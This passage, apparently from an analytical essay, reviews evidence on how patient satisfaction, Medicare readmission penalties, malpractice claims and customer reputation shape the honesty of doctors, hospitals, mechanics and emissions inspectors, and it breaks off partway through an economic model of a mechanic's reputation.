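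Dutch records offer mild support. In *Recently enlisted patients in general practice use more health care resources*, 15.8 per cent of patients who had recently joined a practice received antibiotics in a year, against 13.8 per cent of similar patients who had been there longer. But people may join a practice because they are ill, and the new patients also got more referrals and more prescriptions for other drugs.

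Even where patients have a regular practice, trust does not seem to make refusals painless. In *Antibiotic prescribing and patient satisfaction in primary care*, Ashworth, White and colleagues compared prescribing at 7,800 general practices in England with the results of a national patient survey. Practices that prescribed more antibiotics got higher scores, and antibiotic volume predicted overall satisfaction better than any of the 12 other prescribing measures tested.

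Ashworth and colleagues estimate that a practice prescribing half as many antibiotics would score only 1 to 2 per cent lower on patient satisfaction. They compared practices rather than individual visits, only 36 per cent of patients answered the survey, and satisfied patients may differ from others in ways the study could not measure. The study doesn't show that English doctors prescribed antibiotics to keep patients, but practices that prescribed more still scored higher even though patients could return to them.

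### What returning patients reward

Under the earlier formula, whether honesty is the better strategy depends on whether gaming drives clients away more often than honest work does. For antibiotics, the answer depends on how long after the visit one measures. In *Evaluation of Multisite Programmatic Bundle to Reduce Unnecessary Antibiotic Prescribing*, 6.9 per cent of patients given an antibiotic sought care again for a respiratory problem within 14 days, compared with 9.7 per cent of those not given one. A clinic that counted every quick return as a failure would therefore give its doctors another reason to prescribe.

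Over a longer period the pattern reverses. Adamu and colleagues pooled three British trials that counted return visits for similar infections, mostly those made a month or more after the first visit. Patients assigned to antibiotics were 10 per cent more likely to come back (95 per cent confidence interval from 1 per cent less likely to 23 per cent more likely). Adding observational studies did not change the estimate but made it much more precise. This is probably because patients who recover after taking antibiotics learn to see a doctor for their next cold.

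Adamu and colleagues also describe American urgent care centres, where chance largely determined which clinician a patient saw. Patients of clinicians who prescribed antibiotics in 81 per cent of visits later made 68.8 visits per 100 patients for respiratory infections, compared with 63.3 for patients of clinicians who prescribed them in 42 per cent. The extra visits burden an overworked practice but bring income to a doctor who is paid per visit, so repeat business can reward doctors for prescribing needless antibiotics, much as it can reward car inspectors for leniency.

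Seeing a regular doctor may still improve what happens after a prescription. *Continuity and locum use for acute consultations* (2025) compared British patients who had received an antibiotic. After adjustment for age and other illnesses, those who had seen their regular doctor went longer before consulting again than those who had seen another doctor or a temporary one. The study can't show whether regular doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics, because everyone in the comparison had received one.

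### How much of the gap to credit to the relationship

None of these studies varies only the doctor-patient relationship. The relationship alone can't explain Ray's 21-point gap between video companies and primary care, because the primary care doctors could also examine the child in person. Wittman and colleagues found a gap of about 8 points when both groups used video, but that gap also includes any effects of differences in how ill the children were, access to records, doctors' training and the companies' incentives. Li's study suggests that such differences can produce a 15-point gap even between two groups of doctors who were both strangers to their patients.

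Training and clear rules are a more likely explanation for low antibiotic prescribing than a continuing relationship between doctor and patient. Included Health's doctors prescribed few antibiotics without such a relationship. Rood reports in *How a Quality Improvement Project Increased the Appropriateness of Antibiotic Prescribing* that guidelines and better communication raised the share of appropriate antibiotic prescribing at the Cleveland Clinic to 97 per cent. A reasonable guess is that the relationship itself prevents antibiotic prescriptions in a few of every hundred American children's visits for these infections, though it could be none. There is no clear sign of a benefit for adults, and in Hong Kong the relationship may have led to more prescribing.

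## Hospital readmission penalties and malpractice claims

In the antibiotic studies, doctors faced no penalty if a needless prescription caused trouble later. American hospitals do face financial penalties for some later outcomes. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme that covers most Americans over 65, cuts its payments to hospitals whose patients come back too often within 30 days of going home. These readmissions are common, and Medicare pools them into a yearly score for each hospital. Patients can also sue over careless treatment, but malpractice claims are rare, and each one concerns a single patient and usually takes years to settle.

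### Satisfied patients and their later health

Hospitals would have less need for readmission penalties and malpractice claims as signals if satisfied patients reliably did well afterwards. Two large American studies reached different conclusions about whether they do. *Relationship Between Patient Satisfaction With Inpatient Care and Hospital Readmission Within 30 Days* (Boulding, Glickman and colleagues, 2011) compared hospitals' average scores on a patient survey with their readmission rates for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. The data covered about 1,800 to 2,600 hospitals, depending on the illness. Hospitals with more satisfied patients had lower readmission rates, even after allowing for how closely each hospital followed clinical guidelines. Satisfaction predicted readmissions better than the guideline scores did.

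*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) followed individuals instead of hospitals, using a national survey in which about 52,000 adults rated their doctors over the previous year. Compared with the least satisfied quarter, the most satisfied quarter had 12 per cent higher odds of a hospital admission in the following year and spent about 9 per cent more on health care. Their risk of dying was 26 per cent higher over an average of nearly four years (95 per cent confidence interval, 5 to 53 per cent).

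Both studies have weaknesses. The survey that Boulding and colleagues used goes out between two days and six weeks after discharge, so some patients may already have been readmitted when they filled it in, and rated the hospital lower as a result. It also covers adults of all ages, whereas the readmission rates cover only Medicare patients. In Fenton's study, seriously ill people, who were more likely to die, may also have seen their doctors more often, grown closer to them and so rated them higher. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for chronic diseases and for how people rated their own health. When they excluded the people in the worst health, the association between satisfaction and mortality grew stronger, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

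The two findings are compatible. Patients can tell whether a nurse explained their pills clearly, and a clear explanation may keep them out of hospital for the next month. But they usually can't tell whether they needed the pills. A satisfaction score could therefore predict patients' health fairly well for the first 30 days but poorly over the following four years.

### What Medicare charges for a readmission

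Hospitals once had a financial reason to be careless about discharge, because Medicare usually paid for a second stay as well as the first. Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in 2010 to remove that incentive, and penalties began in October 2012. *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, a page by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists the six conditions and procedures the program covers: heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic lung disease, heart bypass surgery and planned hip or knee replacement. Readmission to any hospital within 30 days, whatever the cause, counts against the hospital that discharged the patient, with few exceptions for planned treatment.

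Hospitals that treat sicker patients have more readmissions, so CMS adjusts for risk. *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2020), an appendix to a study of the programme, describes the method. For each condition, CMS fits a statistical model to three years of patient data, using age, sex and recorded illnesses. It then calculates a readmission rate for each hospital that includes the hospital's own estimated tendency to have patients return, and divides it by the rate the same patients would have had at an average hospital. A ratio above 1 counts as an excess. The method also pulls a small hospital's result towards the national average, because a few chance readmissions could otherwise greatly worsen its score.

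For each condition with a ratio above 1, CMS multiplies the excess by what Medicare paid the hospital for that condition. It adds up these amounts and divides by the hospital's total Medicare payments:

penalty rate = sum of [(ratio − 1) × payments for the condition] ÷ total payments

CMS then cuts its basic payment for every Medicare inpatient in the coming year by that percentage, up to 3 per cent. Conditions with ratios below 1 count as zero, so good results for pneumonia cannot offset bad ones for heart failure.

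MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives an example in *Mandated report* (2018). A hospital admits 100 patients with a condition that has a national readmission rate of 20 per cent, so CMS expects 20 to return. 24 return, but CMS adjusts that number towards the average, to 22, so the ratio is 22/20, or 1.1. If Medicare pays $10,000 for each admission, it paid $1 million for the 100 patients, and the penalty is 0.1 × $1 million, or $100,000. For a hospital with $20 million in total Medicare payments, that is a cut of 0.5 per cent.

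The two excess readmissions in this example would have cost Medicare only about $20,000, so the penalty is five times the cost. MedPAC notes that the multiple is larger for conditions with fewer readmissions. The multiple would be 25 at a national rate of 4 per cent, as for hip and knee replacements.

Four readmissions above the expected number led to a $100,000 penalty for the hospital, or $25,000 each. Medicare would pay the hospital roughly $10,000 for each second stay. With the penalty, a readmission that used to bring in $10,000 now leaves the hospital about $15,000 worse off, before treatment costs.

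When that much money depends on a late signal, the signal becomes a target too. A hospital can avoid the loss by keeping its patients well. It can also record more illnesses so that CMS expects more readmissions, treat returning patients without formally admitting them, or delay admitting them until day 31. The last three are gaming, just as prescribing an antibiotic to please a patient is, although they raise a late score instead of an immediate one.

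The penalty is also slow. MedPAC notes that the penalties for fiscal year 2018, which began in October 2017, depended on patients discharged between July 2013 and June 2016. The first penalties depended partly on patients discharged in 2008, before Congress passed the law.

### How much of the fall the penalties caused

According to MedPAC, unadjusted readmission rates fell by 3.0 percentage points for heart attack, 2.2 for heart failure and 1.7 for pneumonia between 2010 and 2016. The average drop for conditions outside the programme was 0.7 points. In a survey that Gupta cites, 71 per cent of managers at penalised hospitals said the programme had significantly affected their work on readmissions, as did 59 per cent of those at other hospitals.

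*Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021) gives the most favourable of the careful estimates. Gupta compared hospitals that had many readmissions in 2006–07, and so had the most reason to expect a penalty, with hospitals that had few. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, any extra fall in the first group after the penalties began was a response to them. Gupta concludes that hospitals' responses account for two-thirds of the fall in readmissions. About half of that effect, or about a third of the whole fall, came from better care. The rest of the effect came from hospitals being more selective about which returning patients they admitted.

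Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, reject this method. They repeated Gupta's comparison with a separate estimate for each year. For heart attack and heart failure, hospitals with high readmissions in 2006–07 were already on a different trend up to three years before the programme took effect. Only the pneumonia results showed no such difference. Regression to the mean is one possible reason, since a hospital with unusually many readmissions in one period will tend to have fewer in the next, with or without a penalty. Gupta had recognised this danger. *The Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, a 2018 conference abstract, reports no difference in the earlier trends, so the two sides disagree about whether the trends differed as well as about method.

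Ziedan and Kaestner also doubt that hospitals could have reduced readmissions so much. In their version of Gupta's analysis, the penalty cut heart attack readmissions by 22 per cent. Yet one review they cite estimates that only 27 per cent of readmissions are preventable, and MedPAC has put the share at 11 per cent. Doctors struggle to predict which patients will return, and trials have not found any single measure that consistently prevents readmissions. About two-thirds of 30-day readmissions happen after the first week, when they depend more on the patient and on other doctors. This is a good argument against large improvements in care, but a weaker one against Gupta's total, because a hospital can reduce readmissions without improving care, by turning patients away.

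Ziedan and Kaestner based their own estimate on the shape of the penalty formula. A hospital pays nothing if its ratio is below 1, and above 1 it pays more as the ratio rises. If the size of the penalty changes what hospitals do, a graph of hospitals' later readmissions against their earlier ratios should bend at 1. Ziedan and Kaestner found little sign of a bend and concluded that the programme had little effect.

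This design has the advantage of not requiring hospitals to have been on parallel paths. But it measures only the effect of a slightly larger penalty on hospitals near the threshold, which is part of what the programme might have done. A hospital with a ratio of 0.98 can't be sure of staying below 1, and may work just as hard as one at 1.02. If every hospital near the threshold responded to the threat, the graph would have no bend even though readmissions had fallen everywhere. Gupta's comparison would also miss an effect common to all hospitals, but it includes those far above the threshold, which had the most money at stake.

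### Extra diagnosis codes

Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) found in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated* that part of the fall in risk-adjusted readmissions was an artifact of a change in Medicare's billing system. Claims had room for nine or ten diagnosis codes until about the start of 2011, when a new format raised the limit to 25. In November 2010, 81 per cent of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses, and by January 2011, 70 per cent listed eleven or more.

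Recording more diagnoses makes patients look sicker, which raises the model's expected number of readmissions. If extra codes raised that number from 20 to 22 in MedPAC's example, the hospital's ratio would drop from 1.1 to 1 even though the same number of patients came back.

Ody and colleagues recalculated the rates using only the first nine codes on each claim. Between April 2010 and September 2012, readmissions fell 1.04 percentage points a year faster than before when all the codes were counted, but only 0.54 points faster, 48 per cent less, when nine were. The smaller figure still adds up to an extra fall of 1.35 points over the 30 months, so the billing change can't explain all of the faster decline.

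It is also unclear whether the penalties caused the remaining fall. Ody and colleagues point out that readmission rates were already higher for the conditions in the programme. If rates of 20 and 10 per cent both fall by a tenth, the first drops by 2 percentage points and the second by 1, and someone comparing the drops in points would credit the difference to the penalties. After allowing for this, Ody and colleagues could not distinguish the fall in the programme from the fall in conditions and hospitals outside it. Either the penalties had no effect, or they reduced readmissions throughout the health system by about half as much as earlier studies had estimated.

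Ibrahim and colleagues (2018) compared hospitals in the programme with small rural hospitals that Congress had exempted. As MedPAC summarises their results, patients' recorded severity accounted for 63 per cent of the extra fall in risk-adjusted readmissions at hospitals in the programme. MedPAC objects that the rural hospitals make a poor comparison because Medicare reimburses their costs, so they gain less from recording every illness. Between 2010 and 2012, auditors paid by commission also increased the value of the hospital claims they denied from $60 million to $2.1 billion, often because they judged a short stay unnecessary. Hospitals responded by not admitting some of their milder cases, so the patients they did admit really were sicker.

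Most of this was probably not gaming. The risk model relies mainly on diagnoses from the year before the admission, so a hospital would have had to exaggerate patients' illnesses well in advance. A change that affected every hospital equally would also not have reduced their penalties, because CMS compares hospitals with one another. The change did mislead researchers who compared one year with another.

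Changes in coding don't affect the raw readmission rates, which fell most for the conditions in the programme. The penalties probably prevented some readmissions, but the evidence doesn't show precisely how much of the fall they caused. Gupta's estimate of two-thirds is closer to an upper limit than to a settled figure.

### Patients who returned but were not admitted

Hospitals can care for a patient "under observation" for a day or more, in a hospital bed but without a formal admission. These stays do not count as readmissions, so critics of the programme suspected that hospitals were simply relabelling returning patients.

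MedPAC found that hospitals substituted observation stays or emergency department visits for readmissions much less than critics feared. From 2011 to 2013, the rise in observation stays could account for only 20 to 25 per cent of the fall in readmissions. The penalties may not explain even that much of the rise, since long observation stays grew by 22.2 per cent among recently discharged patients and by 22.1 per cent among Medicare patients in general, and auditors had given hospitals a reason to use observation for everyone. Recently discharged patients' share of emergency department visits barely changed, from 4.61 per cent in 2010 to 4.66 per cent in 2016.

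Gupta found stronger evidence of gaming among patients who returned to an emergency department. When a recently discharged patient is readmitted, the score of the hospital that discharged them suffers, even if a different hospital readmits them. According to *The Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, hospitals facing a penalty became much less likely to readmit their own patients, but no less likely to readmit other hospitals' patients. They appear to have put more of their own patients under observation.

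A general improvement in treatment should have affected both groups of patients. Regression to the mean could still explain part of the difference, because Gupta identified high-risk hospitals by their own past readmission rates. The national figures are consistent with Gupta's finding, since hospitals could change their treatment of one group without much effect on the total.

An earlier version of *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* reported suggestive evidence that the change in admissions harmed the patients it affected. Some of the patients hospitals declined to admit may still have been better off at home, since hospital stays carry risks of infection, medication errors and loss of strength. The programme was meant to reduce unnecessary stays.

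Gupta also found no sign that hospitals delayed readmissions until day 31, just after the penalty window closes. Such delays should have raised readmissions between days 31 and 60, but the effect in that period was small and statistically insignificant. This result also counts slightly against the idea that care improved, because patients who left hospital in better health might be expected to return less often in the second month too.

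The changes in care that Gupta could observe varied by condition. Patients with heart attacks received more procedures, such as angioplasty, which opens blocked arteries. For pneumonia, hospitals followed recommended practices more closely but spent less on each initial stay. Care for heart failure did not measurably improve, and hospitals followed recommended practices less closely. Stays did not get longer for any of the three conditions, and patients did not see a family doctor more often in their first week at home. Managers told Gupta that they had improved their discharge checklists and helped patients take their medication as prescribed, but billing records mostly don't include such changes.

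CMS now has measures of "excess days in acute care", which count days that patients spend under observation or in the emergency department as well as days after readmission. A hospital therefore cannot improve its score just by changing a patient's label. But these measures belong to a separate programme. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) explains that hospitals in this programme lose money for failing to report their results, not for poor results.

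### Deaths after discharge

If hospitals were turning away patients who needed a bed, some might have died. In 2017 a team led by the cardiologist Ankur Gupta studied 115,245 heart failure patients at 416 hospitals. MedPAC reports that the team found the risk-adjusted share who died within a year rose from 31.3 to 36.3 per cent after the programme began. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries Hospitalized for Heart Failure, Acute Myocardial Infarction, and Pneumonia* (Wadhera et al., 2018) found that deaths in the 30 days after discharge rose for heart failure and pneumonia, mainly among patients whom hospitals had not readmitted.

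These results may mean that the penalties harmed patients, but other explanations are possible. Heart failure admissions per head of the Medicare population fell by 14 per cent between 2010 and 2016, as hospitals treated milder cases without admitting them, so the patients they did admit were sicker. The use of hospice care, which is for people near the end of life, also doubled among the patients Ankur Gupta's team studied. When the team left out hospice patients, the rise in 30-day deaths was no longer statistically significant, although a smaller rise in deaths over a year remained. Wadhera and colleagues found no significant increase relative to earlier trends when they counted all deaths within 45 days of admission, including those in hospital.

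Dharmarajan and colleagues (2017) examined whether deaths rose most at the hospitals that cut readmissions most. Across about 3,500 hospitals, those that reduced heart failure readmissions more tended to do very slightly better on deaths (the correlation between the two changes was 0.066). MedPAC reached a similar conclusion in its own analysis. Atul Gupta found that the penalties reduced deaths from heart attack.

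The programme probably did not increase deaths overall, but averages for whole hospitals could hide harm to a small group of patients who should have been admitted. *Impact of pay-for-performance on hospital readmissions in Lebanon* (2024), a study of a similar scheme, still describes the American programme's effects on mortality as a subject of considerable debate.

The penalties have become routine. Parduhn (2026), in *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions*, reports that CMS is reducing payments to 2,334 hospitals, or 80 per cent, in fiscal year 2027. These are the first penalties to count patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of Medicare's members. Most penalties are small. In 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS*, only about 8 per cent of hospitals lost 1 per cent or more. A study that Ziedan and Kaestner cite found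 that 53 per cent of hospitals were penalised in every one of the first five years. Ziedan and Kaestner suspect that many of these hospitals treat patients whose disadvantages the risk model misses. If so, the recurring penalties reflect how poor or sick a hospital's patients are more than how good its recent care was. Since fiscal year 2019, CMS has compared hospitals with others that treat similar shares of low-income patients, which should reduce the problem.

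### Malpractice claims

In a malpractice case, lawyers and medical experts examine what happened to one patient and try to trace the injury to a doctor's decision. This attributes responsibility much more precisely than readmission penalties do, because Medicare doesn't try to establish why a particular patient came back or who was responsible. But the process is slow and expensive, and most injuries never go through it.

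*Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. Claims took an average of five years from injury to resolution, and a third took six years or more. By then, the doctor may have changed jobs or stopped using the technique, much as an AI company may have retired the model at issue in a lawsuit.

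The best-known evidence on how few injuries lead to claims comes from New York. In *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, Localio, Lawthers and colleagues (1991) matched about 30,000 hospital records from 1984 with the state's malpractice claims. Doctors who reviewed the records judged that negligence had injured 280 of the patients, only eight of whom had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the state, Localio and colleagues estimated that about 1.5 per cent of patients injured by negligence had filed a claim.

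Most of the claims in the New York sample came from patients whose records showed no negligent injury. Studdert's reviewers, by contrast, found an error in about 60 per cent of claims, no error in 37 per cent and no injury in 3 per cent. The insurers, juries and judges who decided the claims did better than chance, since patients received money in 73 per cent of claims for injuries caused by error and 28 per cent of claims for injuries without error. These percentages are approximate because reviewers often disagree about what counts as negligence, especially when they already know that the patient did badly.

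If 1.5 per cent of negligent injuries lead to a claim and 73 per cent of those claims succeed, about one negligent injury in a hundred leads to a payment. The two figures come from different decades and samples, but even if the result were several times higher, most negligent injuries would still lead to no payment. In the earlier formula for when honesty is worthwhile, the chance of a loss would be very small. Doctors often don't bear the loss themselves, because insurers pay most of the compensation and seldom base a doctor's premium on that doctor's own record. A claim still takes up the doctor's time, causes worry and harms the doctor's reputation, and the prospect of one may matter more than its low probability would imply.

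Some doctors attract far more claims than others, and patients' complaints help to predict which ones. *Patient Complaints and Malpractice Risk* (Hickson, Federspiel and colleagues, 2002) studied 645 doctors in a large American medical group over six years. Its model predicted who would be sued from the number of complaints about each doctor, together with the doctor's sex, workload and whether they were a surgeon. Given one doctor who had been sued and one who had not, the model ranked the sued doctor as the higher risk about 81 per cent of the time. Some of that accuracy comes from knowing who was a surgeon, since surgeons face more claims than other doctors.

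This makes complaints a useful early warning, because they arrive years before a verdict. But claims may reflect a doctor's manner as well as the treatment. If a doctor is rude or won't listen, patients may be quicker to complain, and quicker to sue if something goes wrong. A careless doctor with a pleasant manner could escape both complaints and lawsuits. The decision to sue may therefore have some of the same faults as a satisfaction rating, even if the court then examines the treatment carefully.

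### Deterrence and defensive medicine

Research has mostly found no link between liability risk and the quality of care, although the threat of a lawsuit could make doctors more careful. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies that compared care under higher and lower liability risk. Of the 20 studies of deaths outside childbirth, 15 found no link with liability risk. Of the 16 studies of childbirth, nine found no link with outcomes such as birth injuries. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link. The studies that did find a benefit mostly found it in only some of their analyses.

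Most of this research compares places or periods in which the risk of a lawsuit differs only moderately, for example because a state has limited the damages that courts can award. It can't show what would happen if patients lost the right to sue altogether. Deaths are also a crude measure, since most hospital deaths are unrelated to negligence.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, used a more sensitive measure and reached a different conclusion. They examined five states that limited damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005, and measured complications that good care can often prevent, such as infections and objects left inside patients after surgery. The rates of these complications gradually rose relative to states that made no such change. The gradual rise is consistent with hospitals letting their safety routines slip over several years. But the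 evidence comes from only five states, which all acted at about the same time, and the complications were identified from hospitals' billing codes, which can change for reasons unrelated to care, as the readmission research showed.

Fear of lawsuits can also lead doctors to order tests and treatment mainly to protect themselves, a practice known as defensive medicine. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, measured it by comparing patients who could sue with patients who could not. During the period they studied, American service members could not sue over negligent care in military hospitals, but their spouses and children could. Service members could sue if a civilian hospital treated them. When the military closed a base hospital, its patients had to go elsewhere, which changed whether some of them could sue, regardless of their health. Frakes and Gruber estimate that hospitals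 spent about 5 per cent less on inpatients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to the patients.

They call the evidence suggestive, and it may not apply to civilian doctors, whose pay and training differ. Defensive practice can also mean less treatment. In a separate study of childbirth in the same military system, Frakes and Gruber (2020) found that mothers who could not sue had more caesareans.

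Still, unnecessary tests are a predictable response to the threat of lawsuits. Patients seldom recognise overtreatment, and they are much more likely to sue over a missed tumour than over an unnecessary scan.

Readmission penalties, by contrast, give a hospital a reason to do less for a patient who comes back. They probably curbed some careless discharges, but they also encouraged gaming, mainly by making hospitals more reluctant to admit their own returning patients. Malpractice claims may have prevented some complications and led to some defensive spending, but the evidence for both effects is thinner. The penalties influenced everyday decisions more, largely because a hospital manager can calculate what the next readmission will cost, while a doctor has almost no way to know which mistake will lead to a lawsuit.

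## Car repair and emissions tests: returning customers and reputation

Garage owners know that an unhappy customer can go to another garage, whereas doctors can hardly know which mistakes will end in court. Many economists used to think that the risk of losing customers was enough to keep mechanics honest. If a few customers can tell good mechanics from bad ones and talk to their friends, the bad ones should lose business even though most motorists know little about cars. Henry Schneider, then a graduate student in economics, tested this idea with his father's old Subaru.

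Naked Capitalism's *Quelle Surprise! Experts Give Self-Serving Diagnoses* (2007) quotes a New York Times column on how Schneider set up his garage visits. Mechanics working for a consumer group in Montreal inspected the car and found a blown taillight, a small hole in the exhaust pipe and a few other minor problems. They then taught Schneider to create two serious but obvious faults. He could loosen the battery cable, which can stop a car from starting, and drain coolant, which can let the engine overheat. Back in Connecticut, he did both before each of 40 garage visits. Each time, he said the car had failed to start a few times and asked for a thorough inspection.

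Only 27 garages told Schneider about the loose cable, although the problem he described pointed to it. Eleven mentioned the coolant. Ten recommended expensive repairs that the car plainly didn't need, such as a new battery or starter motor. Schneider thought that about a fifth of the garages deserved a pass, and he didn't count the taillight against them.

Schneider's 2012 study covers 91 undercover visits to garages, according to Kerschbamer and Sutter's survey *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2017). To test whether the prospect of repeat business made mechanics more honest, Schneider played two different customers in matched pairs of visits. One had moving boxes in the car and said he was leaving the area. The other gave a home address near the garage and said he wanted a local mechanic he could keep using.

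Mechanics recommended completely unnecessary repairs in about 30 per cent of visits and missed at least one of the prearranged faults in about 80 per cent. (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer give a figure of more than half for unnecessary work because they count repairs instead of visits.) The quality of the diagnosis, the recommended repairs and their prices did not differ significantly between the customer who might become a regular and the one who was moving away.

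The diagnosis fee did differ, averaging $37.70 for the would-be regular and $59.75 for the one-time customer. So the garages do seem to have wanted repeat business, and they competed for it on price, which customers could see, rather than on the quality of a diagnosis they couldn't judge.

Garages probably missed many of the faults through carelessness, since they earn nothing from a fault they don't report. The unnecessary repairs are harder to excuse. Rasch and Waibel (2015), in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, point out that Schneider also found garages more likely to recommend repairs when they had spare capacity, which suggests that some were creating work for themselves.

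### What 91 visits can rule out

Schneider's result is weaker evidence against an effect of reputation than it seems, because the study was small. If the two customers made equal numbers of the 91 visits, and 30 per cent of all visits led to an unnecessary repair, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between their rates would be about 19 percentage points. If the prospect of repeat business halved the rate from 40 per cent to 20, a study of this size would detect the effect only a little more than half the time.

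Rasch and Waibel note that Schneider pooled data from two studies, so the true odds may be worse. If he played the two roles only in his own 40 visits, the chance of detecting a halving of unnecessary repairs drops to a little over one in four, though matching the visits may have helped somewhat. The experiment makes it very unlikely that the hope of repeat business nearly eliminates unnecessary repairs, but a moderate effect is still quite possible.

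The regular customer in Schneider's experiment was also a stranger, who only promised to come back. Anyone can make that promise, and mechanics must hear it often. A customer of ten years might get better treatment, but the experiment didn't include any.

### German garages near the motorway

Rasch and Waibel compared garages near motorway exits with those further away, using tests by the German Automobile Association. The tests recorded overcharging whenever a garage billed for more repairs than the faults it had fixed. Tow trucks usually take a car that breaks down on a motorway to a garage near the next exit, so garages there should see more strangers. Garages within 1.5 kilometres of an exit overcharged more often than those further away.

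Garages in financial trouble also overcharged more. This is consistent with the earlier condition for honesty, because a firm that may soon close has little future business to protect. Garages with many competitors within ten kilometres overcharged less. Rasch and Waibel think this is because customers there can easily get a second opinion, which protects even those who will never return.

All these findings depend on the six of 124 garages that overcharged. Rasch and Waibel call this the study's main limitation. It is serious because reclassifying one or two garages could change the results. The motorway finding also has another possible explanation, which is that a garage might overcharge stranded drivers because they can't easily shop around, without considering repeat business.

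The German study and Schneider's measured different kinds of cheating. A garage that bills for a repair it never did leaves a fault that the owner may later find, but an unnecessary repair leaves no such evidence. Even if both results are right, reputation may deter garages from billing for repairs they never did but not from doing unnecessary ones.

### Sellers and customers in the laboratory

Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a laboratory experiment in which 936 participants played buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. Each buyer had a major or a minor problem, and only the seller knew which. Sellers overcharged 88 per cent of the time when buyers couldn't recognise them from earlier rounds, and 62 per cent of the time when buyers could.

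A rule requiring sellers to fix the problem worked much better. With that rule, buyers and sellers achieved 84 per cent of the possible gains from trade, compared with 18 per cent without safeguards. Letting buyers recognise sellers no longer affected overcharging under the rule.

Most participants in such experiments are students, so the researchers also tested 96 car mechanics as sellers. The mechanics responded to the rules much as the students did, but at first provided more unnecessary treatment. Kerschbamer and Sutter suggest that mechanics may have learned at work that undertreatment gets them into trouble and overtreatment usually goes unnoticed.

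Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013), in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, varied how much buyers knew about sellers' pasts. Some buyers saw only their own past dealings with each seller, while others saw every buyer's. In some groups the sellers set prices, and in others the researchers fixed them. A minor treatment cost the seller 2 and a major one 6, and solving the problem was worth 10 to the buyer. Buyers could see whether their problem had been solved, but not whether they had paid for a major treatment and received a minor one.

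Showing buyers the full record did not reliably reduce cheating. With public records, undertreatment was somewhat lower when prices were fixed and somewhat higher when sellers competed on price, but neither difference was statistically significant. Overcharging was significantly higher with public records when sellers competed on price.

Price competition made both kinds of cheating more common. Sellers who had undertreated people cut their prices in later rounds, and buyers were more willing to go back to them than when prices were fixed. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that in the experiment with 936 participants, competition lowered the average price of a major treatment from 7.3 to 5.7, below the 6 it cost to provide. The rate of undertreatment rose from 53 to 73 per cent. Klein and Leffler's argument about price premiums implies that a good reputation is worth little to a seller who loses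 money on honest work.

Buyers can also draw the wrong conclusion from what they see. *Uncertainty and Reputation Effects in Credence Goods Markets* (Schniter, Tracy and Zika, 2021) describes a market, created for the study, in which a service could fail through bad luck. Buyers tended to give low ratings after such failures and high ratings to experts who might have sold them more than they needed. The ratings did not make trade more efficient.

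A reputation reflects only what customers notice, so it protects them only when they can tell good work from bad. If they blame honest mechanics for bad luck, a mechanic may lose more customers by being honest than by cheating.

### Why Californian garages passed dirty cars

Drivers learn immediately whether their car has passed an emissions inspection. In most of California in the early 1990s, owners needed a certificate every two years and whenever the registration changed. Private garages inspected the cars by measuring the exhaust and checking the emission controls under the bonnet. They could also repair the cars that failed, which gave them a reason to fail more of them.

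Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, reports that inspectors helped cars pass, cutting the share that failed from about 40 per cent to about 20. The comparison is with roadside inspections by state officials, who stopped cars at random and had nothing to gain from the result. An inspector could help a car pass by warming it up before the exhaust test or by checking the parts under the bonnet leniently.

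When new-car dealers inspected newer cars, the cars were no less likely to fail than in the state's own tests. These cars were often still under warranty, so their owners wouldn't have to pay for emission repairs. This exception supports the idea that inspectors were trying to please drivers. Chain stores were stricter than independent garages, and garages with many inspectors were stricter than those with few. Hubbard attributes this to inspectors in large businesses getting little personal benefit from a customer's loyalty.

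Drivers were 30 per cent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Garages with high failure rates also lost business more generally, although the state kept those rates secret. Hubbard estimates that failing one more car a month would eventually cost a garage $97.69 a month in inspection revenue, or $46.71 in profit. By that estimate, failing an extra car was worth it only if the repairs and retest brought in more than about $47 in profit.

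Hubbard sees this as evidence that customers can discipline experts. Drivers could easily change garages, and they behaved as if they thought garages differed a lot and distrusted even the one they had chosen. He suspects that this pressure is weaker in medicine, where changing doctors is harder and patients are less sceptical.

The pressure worked because drivers wanted a pass and saw little value in emission repairs. The exhaust harmed the people who breathed it. Hubbard notes that the authorities therefore wanted to weaken customers' influence in this market, whereas in most expert services they would want to strengthen it.

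### The mechanic who avoids a needed repair

Customers' suspicion can also hurt the customers themselves. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, constructed a model in which a mechanic's wish to look honest destroys all the gains from trade. Each car in the model needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008, *When is Reputation Bad?*). Each motorist comes only once and sees which repairs the mechanic did for earlier customers, but not whether those cars needed them.

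Suppose a correct repair gains the motorist 100, a wrong one loses the motorist 300, and staying at home is worth nothing. An honest mechanic shares these gains and losses, but one mechanic in a hundred is a crook who replaces every engine. A motorist who hires the crook loses 100 on average, so hiring a mechanic makes sense only if the chance of getting a crook is below a half.

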